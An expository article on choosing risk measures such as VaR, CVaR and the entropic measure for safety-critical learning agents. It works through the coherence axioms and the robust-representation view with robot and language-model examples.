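# Which Risk Measure a Safety-Critical Learning Agent Should Optimize, and Why

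## What a risk measure is and how a learning agent uses one

A risk measure is a rule that assigns a single number to a random cost, with higher numbers for riskier costs. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against losses. Engineers use them to make robots and learning programs cautious. The program scores each course of action with a risk measure and takes the one with the lowest score, so it avoids outcomes that the measure penalizes and tolerates those it leaves out. The simplest risk measures are the average cost and the worst possible cost. Three others are the most common in the literature on finance and learning agents: value at risk, conditional value at risk and the entropic risk measure.

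### Costs, policies and episodes

A random cost, written Z, is a cost that depends on chance. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone illustrate risk measures with an imaginary licensing agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit money to cover possible fuel, wear, repair and crash costs. The risk measure is the agency's rule for setting the deposit. An agency indifferent to risk asks for the average cost, and an extremely cautious one asks for the highest possible cost.

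A robot's total cost is usually the sum of many smaller costs, which the robot's own choices influence. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each step and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a table with one action for each state. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) opens with a rescue robot that fits this model if we divide the disaster site into a grid. The cells are then the states, moves between neighboring cells are the actions, and poor visibility and difficult ground make the result of a move uncertain.

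An episode is one run from the starting state to the end. Its total cost is

Z = c_0 + c_1 + ... + c_N,

where c_t is the cost at step t. Many models also discount, which means that they shrink later costs by a constant factor per step. The designer decides what counts as a cost. For the treatment of blood cancer, Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, suggest a step cost that reflects the drug dose and a final cost that reflects how far the patient's blood counts lie from the healthy range. Because chance plays a part at every step, the same policy yields a different Z in each episode. What the policy fixes is the probability distribution of Z, so choosing between policies amounts to choosing between distributions.

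In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. It tries actions, observes the states and costs that follow, and improves its policy from these samples. Most papers in the field use rewards to maximize instead of costs to minimize, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

### Why the average can accept a disaster

An agent in an MDP usually aims to minimize the mean of Z. Suppose the rescue robot has two policies. Policy A takes a long, safe detour and always costs 10. Policy B crosses the rubble. It costs 0 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the robot is lost, at a cost of 500. The mean cost of B is 0.01 × 500 = 5, half that of A, so an agent that minimizes the mean will choose B.

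That can be the right decision. Over 10,000 episodes B costs about 50,000 and A costs 100,000, so an owner with a large fleet who can replace lost robots should prefer B. The argument fails when the cost of 500 represents a loss that later savings cannot make up for, such as a death. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a driverless car, on average, does not crash. People often refuse a gamble even when the safer option has the same average. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a sure reward of 50 with a 5 percent chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, and most people take the sure reward.

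A designer can keep the mean and make the agent avoid the disaster by penalizing it more heavily, but the penalty needed depends on the disaster's probability. If the penalty for losing the robot exceeded 1,000, the mean of B would exceed 10 and the agent would take the detour. For a disaster ten times rarer, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000. The designer must therefore already know how likely the disaster is under each policy, which is what the agent was supposed to find out. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting penalties in this way quickly turns into hacking, and that careless adjustments can make a robot behave irrationally. A defender of the mean can still argue that rationality requires only a penalty that accurately reflects how bad the disaster is, set once, and this argument has force where such a penalty exists.

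### Five measures, one example

The **mean**, E[Z], weights every cost by its probability. For B it is 5.

The **worst case** is the largest cost that has any chance of occurring, here 500. It would still be 500 if the disaster had a probability of one in a billion, which makes it hard to use in practice. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car required to rule out every crash could not drive at all. Wang and Chapman nevertheless consider the worst case suitable when engineers can reliably bound the disturbances a system will meet and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. They say it has been very successful in aerospace.

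**Value at risk (VaR)** is the smallest z that the cost Z exceeds with probability at most alpha, or P(Z > z) ≤ alpha. At alpha = 0.05, Policy B has a VaR of 0, because its cost exceeds 0 with probability only 0.01. The size of the disaster does not affect this result, so the VaR would still be 0 if the loss were five million. If alpha were just below 0.01, however, the VaR would jump to 500.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)**, which finance calls expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. In the worst five of every hundred episodes under B, one costs 500 and four cost 0, so the average is 100. Wang and Chapman give a formula that yields the same number and also covers less tidy distributions:

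CVaR = VaR + (1/alpha) E[max(Z − VaR, 0)].

For B this is 0 + (0.01 × 500)/0.05 = 100. At alpha = 1 the CVaR equals the mean, and as alpha shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. (Some authors label the same quantity by 1 − alpha, so their "95 percent CVaR" is the CVaR at alpha = 0.05.) The example does not depend on a precise choice of alpha, since any value below one half gives B a CVaR above 10. In other problems the choice matters more, and there is no general rule for making it. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), practitioners typically take alpha from regulation or try several values and compare the results.

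The **entropic risk measure** is (1/theta) log E[exp(theta Z)], where a larger theta means more aversion to risk. The exponential gives large costs more weight in the average, and taking the logarithm and dividing by theta converts the result back into units of cost. With theta = 0.01, the disaster under B becomes exp(5), about 148, and a cost of 0 becomes 1. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 148, or about 2.47. Its logarithm is about 0.91, and dividing by theta gives about 91.

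Textbooks often explain theta as a penalty on variance, because for small theta the entropic measure is close to the mean plus theta/2 times the variance. Wang and Chapman note that this approximation requires the product of theta and the variance to be small. Policy B has a variance of 2,475, so the product is about 25, and the approximation gives 17 when the true value is 91. This explanation of theta is therefore badly off for a rare, large loss, the case where a designer would most want to rely on it.

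| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 5 | B |
| VaR, alpha = 0.05 | 10 | 0 | B |
| Entropic, theta = 0.01 | 10 | about 91 | A |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.05 | 10 | 100 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 500 | A |

All five measures give A the same value because its cost is certain. At this alpha, VaR ranks B ahead of A by a wider margin than the mean does, even though VaR is supposed to be a measure for cautious people.

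### Objective or limit, static or nested

An agent can take the risk measure as its objective and look for the policy with the lowest risk. Or it can pursue some other goal and treat the measure as a limit, so that only policies whose risk stays below a threshold r are open to it. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, study the problem

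minimize E[C] subject to CVaR(D) ≤ r,

where C is the ordinary running cost and D is a separate cost that records what the designer wants to keep in check. They also treat a limit on the probability that D reaches a given level, which engineers call a chance constraint and which amounts to a limit on VaR. Their algorithms add a penalty to the ordinary cost, proportional to the amount by which the policy breaks the limit, and raise the weight of that penalty until the policy complies.

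An agent whose objective is to minimize risk always gains by lowering it further. If risk is only subject to a limit r, the agent gains nothing by going below r, and it will raise its risk to r if doing so helps with its other goal.

The choice of measure matters just as much when risk is limited rather than optimized. If the rescue robot must keep its risk below 20, policy B passes when risk is measured by the mean and fails when it is measured by CVaR. The same problem has come up in training language models. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping the average of a separate harm score under a threshold. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an acceptable average does not rule out rare, severe harms, so they constrain the whole distribution of harm. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement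 Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) keeps average reward as the goal and places a CVaR limit on a quantity such as a robot's velocity. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead makes CVaR the training objective and lets the user change alpha when the model is in use.

A designer must also decide when to apply the measure. A static risk measure applies once, at the start, to the total cost of the episode. A nested one applies again at every step, working back from the end. Writing rho for the measure, an episode with three costs has

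static risk: rho(c_0 + c_1 + c_2)

nested risk: c_0 + rho(c_1 + rho(c_2)),

where c_0 is already known and each rho in the nested formula uses the probabilities as they stand at that step. Other names for nested risk are dynamic, recursive and iterated risk. For the mean, both formulas give the same number. For CVaR they generally do not, and the policies differ too. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, note that a static measure may let the agent pass through very risky states as long as the risk of the episode as a whole stays in hand, while a nested one tends to make it more careful, sometimes too careful. For the entropic measure with discounting, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, prove that the gap between the two values, for a fixed policy, vanishes as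 theta goes to zero.

### From finance to learning agents

Control engineers had their own risk measure before they borrowed any from finance. A 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson replaced the mean in a Markov decision process (MDP) with an exponential criterion, which underlies the entropic risk measure. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace the term "risk-sensitive Markov decision process" to that paper.

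VaR was the main risk measure in finance in the 1990s. In a talk abstract titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath complained that using VaR can discourage diversification, the spreading of money over several investments. In a journal article of the same title, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), including Heath, set out four properties that a risk measure should have and called measures with all four "coherent". Unlike VaR, CVaR is coherent. Soon afterwards, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev developed methods that made optimizing CVaR practical for large problems.

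Reinforcement learning researchers then adopted the framework from finance, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) recounts, and CVaR became the measure they have studied most. Majumdar and Pavone brought the axioms to robotics. They complained that roboticists had hardly asked what makes a risk measure good, and cited the Basel Committee's decision to replace VaR with CVaR in bank regulation as a sign of how much the answer can matter.

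A bank can use a risk measure just to score a portfolio its traders have already put together. A learning agent uses the score to choose its next action. This makes it harder to decide which properties the measure must have, because the agent acts repeatedly, learns from samples and searches for whatever the measure leaves out.

A small chance of disaster in each episode adds up over many episodes. One episode of policy B ends in disaster with probability 0.01, but a hundred episodes contain at least one disaster with probability 0.63. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for language models. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million, a million queries a day produce about one harmful answer daily.

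Learning from samples creates another problem, because the samples may contain no disaster. After fifty episodes of policy B, there is about a 60 percent chance that the agent has never seen one. The estimated cost of B is then 0 under all five measures, including the worst case, so the agent will choose B whichever measure it uses. Angell and colleagues showed how misleading small samples can be by giving 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained to refuse them. The model responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, but 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same weakness in training, where the usual methods learn from the model's own outputs and may seldom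 encounter the worst ones.

A learning agent's use of a risk measure differs most from an accountant's in that the agent searches over policies. Majumdar and Pavone construct two nearly identical costs. The first is slightly lower in a middling outcome, 1.99 against 2, and enormously higher in an outcome with probability 0.2. At alpha = 0.3, the first has a VaR of 1.99 and the second a VaR of 2. A risk manager might never come across such a pair, but an agent that compares thousands of policies by their VaR will take the 0.01 reduction wherever it can find one, however much it raises the cost in the outcomes that VaR does not count.

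## The axioms, one by one, and what each asks of an agent

An axiom for risk measures states how the risk score must behave when the costs change. Positive homogeneity, for example, requires that doubling every cost doubles the risk. Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for finance: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Later work added convexity, comonotone additivity and law invariance. Majumdar and Pavone argued in 2017 that the risk measures robots use should satisfy these axioms too. Each axiom rules out some ways of being cautious, and its justification usually comes from banking, so that justification needs checking before the axiom is applied to a learning agent.

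### Capital for a bank, a deposit for a robot

In finance, the risk of a position is a capital requirement, the smallest amount of money that must be added to make the position acceptable to a supervisor. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, derive two of the axioms from this definition. If a position is acceptable, so is any position that never loses more, which gives monotonicity. If a position needs 50 in capital, the same position with a further sure loss of 10 needs 60, which gives translation invariance. A measure with these two properties is called a monetary risk measure.

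Majumdar and Pavone replace the supervisor with their imaginary licensing agency and the capital with the deposit it demands from a robot's owner. To make the deposit meaningful, they add an assumption, numbered zero, that all costs are in money. They contrast this with control problems in which the cost is a more abstract penalty. Much of reinforcement learning uses such penalties. A designer who sets the penalty for a collision at 100 and for a wasted second at 1 has seldom worked out what either is worth, so an axiom that relies on money needs another justification.

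Papers that work with rewards instead of costs reverse the signs. For example, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires risk measures to be concave rather than convex.

### Monotonicity

*If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then rho(Z) ≤ rho(Z′).*

If one robot car costs no more than another in sunshine and no more in rain, the agency may not demand a larger deposit for it. This sounds too obvious to state, yet a popular measure in robotics violates it. The mean-variance measure is E[Z] + beta Var[Z], where beta sets the weight on variance. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers across four equally likely disturbances, with beta = 1:

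| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Z′ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

The second controller never has a lower cost than the first and has a higher cost in one outcome, but the measure gives it a lower risk. Wasting 1 in the luckiest outcome brings its costs closer together, which reduces the variance by enough to outweigh the rise in the mean. An agent that minimizes this measure may therefore learn to waste fuel whenever things go well.

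A smaller beta fixes the problem only when costs are small enough. In this example the agent chooses wrongly whenever beta exceeds about 0.44. With a beta of 0.1 it chooses correctly, but it chooses wrongly again if all costs are multiplied by five, because variance grows with the square of the costs while the mean grows only in proportion to them.

The semi-deviation avoids this by penalizing only costs above the mean. It squares each excess, averages the squares over all outcomes and takes the square root. Adding it to the mean gives 3.29 for the first controller and 3.39 for the second, which ranks them correctly. The sum is monotone as long as the weight on the semi-deviation is at most one.

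Monotonicity requires that less harm in every outcome never count as more risk. This requirement does not depend on money, markets or diversification, and there is no good reason to exempt an agent from it.

### Translation invariance

*For any constant c, rho(Z + c) = rho(Z) + c.*

If the owner must also pay a fixed fee of c, the deposit rises by c. Therefore rho(Z − rho(Z)) = 0, so the deposit is the amount that brings the remaining risk to zero. The axiom also puts risk in the same units as cost, so a limit such as "risk below 20" has a clear meaning. Variance alone fails this axiom because adding a certain cost leaves it unchanged.

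Under translation invariance, adding the same certain loss to every option cannot change an agent's choice. Suppose a robot with a 100-unit battery can either spend 4 units of charge for certain or take an even chance of spending 0 or 7. If it takes the gamble after using 5 units, it must also take it after using 95, when the gamble would strand it half the time. The designer can fix this by adding a separate penalty for stranding. The axiom is then harmless, but this depends on the designer recognizing that running out of charge is worse than using it.

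Economists have also criticized translation invariance within finance. A bank sets capital aside today against losses that fall later, and the axiom adds the two together as if they were in the same unit. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, object that this assumes a discount rate that carries no risk. They weaken the axiom so that a sure future cost of c raises today's capital requirement by at most c. An agent whose costs are of different kinds faces the same difficulty. For treating blood cancer, Wang and Chapman suggest adding a cost for the drug dose to a cost for abnormal blood counts. Translation invariance then lets a sure increase in the dose be traded exactly for some reduction in the risk to the blood counts, at a rate that somebody has to choose.

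### Positive homogeneity

*For any factor k ≥ 0, rho(kZ) = k rho(Z).*

Majumdar and Pavone defend this axiom by comparing the scaling of costs to a change of units. If the agency counts in cents instead of dollars, every cost becomes a hundred times as large, and the deposit should too.

The argument proves less than it seems to. The entropic risk measure violates the axiom, but it copes with a change of units perfectly well if the designer changes theta too. Theta multiplies a cost inside the exponential, so it has units of its own, "per dollar" or "per cent". Writing rho_theta for the entropic measure,

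rho_theta(kZ) = k rho_(k theta)(Z).

Converting dollars to cents therefore requires dividing theta by 100, which keeps the deposit worth the same amount. A designer who forgets will change how cautious the agent is, but this is a practical nuisance, not a flaw in the measure.

Positive homogeneity rules out any measure under which a harm ten times as large is more than ten times as risky. Policy B in the rescue robot example has a loss of 500 with probability 0.01 and no loss otherwise. If that loss is multiplied by ten, the policy's CVaR at alpha = 0.05 rises from 100 to 1,000, while its entropic risk at theta = 0.01 rises from about 91 to about 4,540, a factor of about fifty. Which answer is better depends on whether ten losses of 500 are exactly as bad as one loss of 5,000. They may be if the losses are repair bills, but not if the larger loss would close a hospital or end the project.

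Föllmer and Weber raise the same doubt about banks. Under a positively homogeneous measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable however much the bank scales it up, which they call "questionable from a financial point of view." An agent that controls the scale of its own activity could exploit this property.

### Subadditivity

*For any two costs, rho(Z + Z′) ≤ rho(Z) + rho(Z′).*

The capital requirement for two positions together must not exceed the sum of their separate requirements. Otherwise, a bank could lower its requirement by splitting in two. In the robotics version, the deposit for two robots running together must not exceed the sum of their separate deposits. Majumdar and Pavone explain that one robot can hedge against the other's failure, so the axiom rewards redundancy.

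Suppose two robots fail independently, each with probability 0.04, and each failure causes a loss of 100. At alpha = 0.05, each robot has a VaR of 0, because 0.04 is below 0.05. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above 0.05, so the pair has a VaR of 100, even though the separate VaRs add up to 0.

Each robot has a CVaR of (0.04 × 100)/0.05 = 80. Both robots fail with probability 0.0016, for a loss of 200, and single failures, each with a loss of 100, make up the remaining 0.0484 of the worst 5 percent. The pair's CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the individual CVaRs.

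The pair is more likely to produce a failure, and VaR reflects this. Majumdar and Pavone accept limits on probability as suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision. But VaR assigned each robot a risk of zero even though its chance of failure was only just below the cutoff, so the sum of the two values did not indicate the pair's risk. How often this happens depends on the costs. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR avoids the problem when costs are jointly normal and alpha is at most one half, because it then equals the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The problem may never arise for a robot whose errors are many, small and bell-shaped, but rare, large losses produce it easily.

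Subadditivity lets engineers certify the parts of a system separately. Suppose one team keeps the risk of a robot's arm below 30 and another keeps the risk of its wheels below 20. Under a subadditive measure, the combined risk is below 50, however the two parts' failures are related. VaR is not subadditive, so the combined risk can exceed 50 even when both teams meet their limits.

Majumdar and Pavone are less sure that diversification applies to every robot. They imagine a humanoid whose cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot is always looking somewhere while it leans, so it cannot perform the two tasks separately, and they ask whether the axiom should be dropped in such cases. The inequality still gives a valid upper bound on the total cost's risk, but the reason for wanting it disappears because no one can choose whether to take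 the two risks together or separately.

### Convexity, and why Föllmer and Schied preferred it

*For any weight w between 0 and 1, rho(wZ + (1 − w)Z′) ≤ w rho(Z) + (1 − w) rho(Z′).*

If a bank splits its money equally between two assets, convexity requires that the risk of the blend not exceed the average of the two assets' risks. Given translation invariance, this follows from a weaker requirement, that a blend be no riskier than the worse of its two positions. Subtracting each position's risk from its cost leaves both with a risk of zero, so the weaker requirement gives their blend a risk of at most zero. Adding back the average of the subtracted amounts then gives the original blend a risk of at most that average.

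Positive homogeneity and subadditivity together imply convexity, so every coherent measure is convex. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, proposed to keep convexity and drop the other two, because risk can grow faster than the size of a position. A bank can sell a small holding at the market price, but it may have to accept a lower price for a holding a hundred times as large. Positive homogeneity excludes this directly. Subadditivity excludes it too, since setting Z′ = Z gives rho(2Z) ≤ 2 rho(Z), so doubling a position can at most double its risk. Convexity allows faster growth and still rewards diversification. Föllmer and Schied called a monotone, translation-invariant, convex measure a convex risk measure, and the entropic measure is their standard example.

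Homogeneity could not be dropped alone, because Föllmer and Weber note that any two of homogeneity, convexity and subadditivity imply the third (provided that a cost of zero has a risk of zero). They also mention a second motive for the change. A bank can often hedge a position only up to some limit, so if the position doubles and the hedge cannot, the risk more than doubles. A fleet's risk can grow in the same way when its rescue crew can recover only one lost robot at a time.

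An agent cannot always blend its options as a bank does. The rescue robot cannot take half the detour and half the rubble. It can toss a coin between them, but that is not blending. In the example of the two failing robots, if the owner splits a load between them so that each failure costs 50, the CVaR falls from 80 to 51.6, because the robots seldom fail together. If the owner instead tosses a coin to decide which robot carries the whole load, the probability of failure is still 0.04, the cost is still 100, and the CVaR stays at 80. More generally, tossing a coin between two policies can never bring the CVaR below the average of their separate CVaRs. The guarantee that convexity provides therefore applies to agents that can share out a load, a fleet or a budget, but not to an agent that must pick one route.

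### Comonotone additivity

*If Z and Z′ never move in opposite directions, then rho(Z + Z′) = rho(Z) + rho(Z′).*

Two costs are comonotone if moving from one outcome to another never raises one cost while lowering the other. Such costs cannot hedge each other, so comonotonic additivity allows no reduction in measured risk for holding them together. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) treats this axiom as a complement to subadditivity, which rewards diversification where it exists.

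If the two robots always fail in the same outcomes, the pair costs 200 with probability 0.04. Its CVaR is 160, exactly twice 80, as the axiom requires. The entropic measure at theta = 0.01 gives each robot a risk of about 6.6. It gives the independent pair 13.3, the sum of the two, because it always adds up for independent costs. But it gives the pair that fails together 22.8, which violates the axiom. Many designers would still want this extra penalty for simultaneous failures, since losing two robots at once may well be more than twice as bad as losing one.

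Comonotone additivity and monotonicity together imply positive homogeneity. Every cost Z is comonotone with itself, so additivity gives rho(2Z) = 2 rho(Z), and monotonicity extends this scaling to every positive factor. Anyone who rejects homogeneity because large harms are disproportionately bad must therefore reject comonotone additivity too.

*The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2024) collects results on what else the axiom excludes, including conflicts with elicitability and time consistency. One conflict concerns gains that cancel out losses. A bank's creditors are hurt by its losses but do not share in its profits, so several authors want to judge a position by its losses alone. The people around a robot are in much the same situation. Suppose that a policy injures a bystander with probability 0.01, at a cost of 100, and otherwise saves its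 owner 50. The worst five of every hundred episodes include one cost of 100 and four savings of 50, so the CVaR at alpha = 0.05 is −20, and the policy passes a limit of 0. Without the savings, the CVaR would be 20 and the policy would fail.

Santos and colleagues prove that few measures avoid this. Among monetary measures that are law invariant and comonotone additive, only VaR and its close variants do, and if the measure must also be coherent, only the worst case does. A designer can avoid the problem by setting all savings to zero before applying CVaR, but this gives up translation invariance. The designer can also record harm to others as a separate cost with its own limit.

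### Law invariance

*If Z and Z′ have the same probability distribution, then rho(Z) = rho(Z′).*

Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the axiom with two equally likely outcomes. One task costs 1 in the first outcome and 10 in the second, and another task reverses these costs. The agency must ask for the same deposit for both tasks.

One practical reason for this is that people who estimate risk from data usually have a list of past costs, from which they can learn the distribution of costs and little else. A learning agent that records only the total cost of each episode has the same limitation.

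The objection is that the distribution leaves out when the harm occurs. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) points out that a huge loss during a financial crisis and an equally likely huge loss in normal times have the same distribution, although a regulator worries much more about the first. A lottery ticket and an insurance contract can also have the same distribution of gains and losses but do very different things for their owner.

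Suppose storms occur on 5 percent of days. One rescue robot fails with probability 0.04 on any day, whatever the weather. Another never fails in calm weather but fails with probability 0.8 in a storm, so its overall failure probability is also 0.04. Every law-invariant measure gives the two robots the same score, even though only the first is reliable in a storm.

To fix this, Wang and Ziegel evaluate the cost separately under several scenarios and combine the results, for example by taking the largest CVaR. At alpha = 0.05, the first robot has a CVaR of 80 in either kind of weather. The second has 0 in calm weather and 100 in a storm, so its score is 100 and the first robot is the better choice. The designer has to choose the scenarios, and the agent has to record which one it was in.

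*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) proposes a different compromise, requiring law invariance only for costs whose distributions the user is confident about. A delivery robot's owner may know the distribution of battery wear from thousands of trips but can only guess how children behave near the robot. Equal estimated distributions are therefore a good reason to give two costs the same score when they come from battery wear, but a poor reason when they depend on how children behave.

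### Which measures satisfy which axioms

The table adds two measures to those already described. The entropic value at risk is the smallest value, over all theta > 0, of (1/theta) log(E[exp(theta Z)]/alpha). It is coherent, but *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (Delbaen, 2015) proves that it is not comonotone additive. The other measure, in the last row, is the largest CVaR over a set of scenarios.

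| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Convex | Comonotone additive | Law invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
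| Entropic value at risk | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean + semi-deviation (weight up to 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean + variance | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Largest CVaR over scenarios | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A "no" means that the measure violates the axiom for some costs, not for all. The row for mean and variance differs from Majumdar and Pavone's table, which lists only law invariance for that measure. The measure is also translation invariant, because adding a certain cost c raises the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged. It is convex too, a property that their table does not list separately.

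### The case for distortion measures

Majumdar and Pavone recommend measures that satisfy all the axioms, and they call these distortion risk metrics. The name comes from a way of calculating them. For a cost that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve P(Z > z). A distortion measure first passes each of these probabilities through an increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and then takes the area:

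rho(Z) = ∫ g(P(Z > z)) dz, from 0 to infinity.

For CVaR, g(u) is u/alpha, capped at 1. A robot that fails with probability 0.04 at a cost of 100 has P(Z > z) = 0.04 for every nonnegative z below 100. At alpha = 0.05, g turns 0.04 into 0.8, and the area under the transformed curve is 80, as before. For VaR, g jumps from 0 to 1 at alpha, so it turns 0.04 into 0, and the area is 0.

Usage of the term "distortion risk measure" varies. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) counts VaR as a distortion measure and notes that it is not coherent because its distortion function g is not concave. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adopts Majumdar and Pavone's axioms, uses the clearer name "coherent distortion risk measures" for the measures that satisfy all of those axioms.

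One argument for this class is its breadth. It runs from the mean to the worst case, with CVaR in between, and a designer can produce new members by averaging CVaRs at different levels. Another is that measures outside the class can make a robot behave unreasonably. Majumdar and Pavone give two examples, the mean-variance table above and a pair of costs for which VaR ignores an enormous loss. These are convincing against mean-variance and VaR, but they don't show any harm from the entropic measure, which the axioms also exclude.

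Majumdar and Pavone think monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance apply to arguably any robot. But they suggest that subadditivity and comonotone additivity may be irrelevant to low-level control, where there is nothing to diversify, and they acknowledge that their class of risk measures may be too narrow for some applications. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) goes further and treats every axiom beyond the two monetary axioms and normalization as convenient but optional for risk-aware behavior.

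The axioms exclude the entropic measure because it is not positively homogeneous. The measure is already convex, so homogeneity would make it subadditive too, and comonotone additivity would itself imply homogeneity. Majumdar and Pavone justify homogeneity by appealing to changes of units, but a designer can handle those by rescaling theta. Homogeneity may still be a sensible simplification for an agent whose costs are repair bills. If large harms are disproportionately bad and the cost function does not already reflect that, a convex measure is easier to defend than a coherent one.

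## Risk aversion as distrust of one's own probabilities

An agent may take the detour because it dislikes a small chance of disaster, or because it suspects that the chance is larger than its estimate. With a coherent or convex risk measure, both reasons lead to the same calculation. Minimizing such a measure amounts to assuming that the agent's probabilities are wrong in the most harmful way possible within limits set by the measure.

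### The representation theorem

A probability model Q assigns a probability to every outcome, and E_Q[Z] is the mean cost under that model. The agent's own model is P. Every coherent measure has a set of models such that

rho(Z) = the largest E_Q[Z] over all Q in the set.

A convex measure has a penalty a(Q) for each model instead:

rho(Z) = the largest value of E_Q[Z] − a(Q) over all Q.

Föllmer and Weber interpret the models as plausible descriptions of the world, each taken "more or less seriously" depending on its penalty. A coherent measure is the special case in which every penalty is zero or infinite.

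The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Each cost is then a list of numbers, one per outcome, and can be treated as a point in space. A cost is acceptable if its risk is at most zero. Convexity makes the set of acceptable costs convex, so a flat surface can separate any unacceptable cost from all of them. The equation of that surface has one weight per outcome. None of the weights can be negative, because monotonicity ensures that lowering an acceptable cost keeps it acceptable. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a probability model.

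A cost is therefore acceptable exactly when its mean under every model Q is at most a(Q), the highest mean that any acceptable cost has under Q. By translation invariance, the risk of Z is the smallest c that makes Z − c acceptable. This requires c ≥ E_Q[Z] − a(Q) for every Q, so the smallest c is the maximum in the formula. If the risk measure is also positively homogeneous, every positive multiple of an acceptable cost is acceptable. If any acceptable cost has a positive mean under Q, its multiples make a(Q) infinite, and otherwise a(Q) is zero.

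VaR is not convex, so it has no representation of this kind.

### The worst model for policy B

For CVaR, the set contains every model that raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/alpha. An opponent who wanted to maximize the agent's mean cost would put as much probability as the limit allows on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, until the probabilities add up to one. These outcomes originally had a total probability of alpha, so the resulting mean cost is the average over the worst alpha fraction of outcomes, which is the CVaR.

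At alpha = 0.05, the opponent can multiply a probability by at most 20. For policy B, which crosses the rubble, it raises the probability of losing the robot from 0.01 to 0.20, leaving a probability of 0.80 that the cost is 0. The mean cost is then 0.20 × 500 = 100, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. The detour, policy A, costs 10 under every model. An agent that minimizes CVaR therefore chooses as if one crossing in five destroyed the robot.

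The entropic measure allows larger changes but charges for them. The charge depends on relative entropy, a measure of how far one model is from another:

D(Q, P) = the sum over outcomes of Q log(Q/P).

It is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise. The penalty is D(Q, P)/theta. To see why, let Q* be the model whose probabilities are proportional to P exp(theta Z). Writing out the definitions gives

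E_Q[Z] − D(Q, P)/theta = (1/theta) log E_P[exp(theta Z)] − D(Q, Q*)/theta.

The last term is never positive and equals zero at Q = Q*, so the maximum is the entropic measure. For policy B at theta = 0.01, the disaster has probability 0.60 under Q*. The mean cost under Q* is 300 and the penalty is 209, so the difference is 91, as before.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) comes from a bound on tail probabilities. For any theta > 0, the Chernoff inequality states that

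P(Z ≥ z) ≤ E[exp(theta Z)]/exp(theta z).

Setting the right-hand side equal to alpha and solving for z gives a cost that Z reaches with probability at most alpha. EVaR is the lowest such cost over all theta. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) prefer EVaR to the entropic measure because it scales with the cost and its risk level is comparable with those of VaR and CVaR.

Its set contains the models with D(Q, P) ≤ log(1/alpha). For each theta, the quantity that EVaR minimizes is the entropic measure plus log(1/alpha)/theta, which equals the largest value over Q of

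E_Q[Z] − (D(Q, P) − log(1/alpha))/theta.

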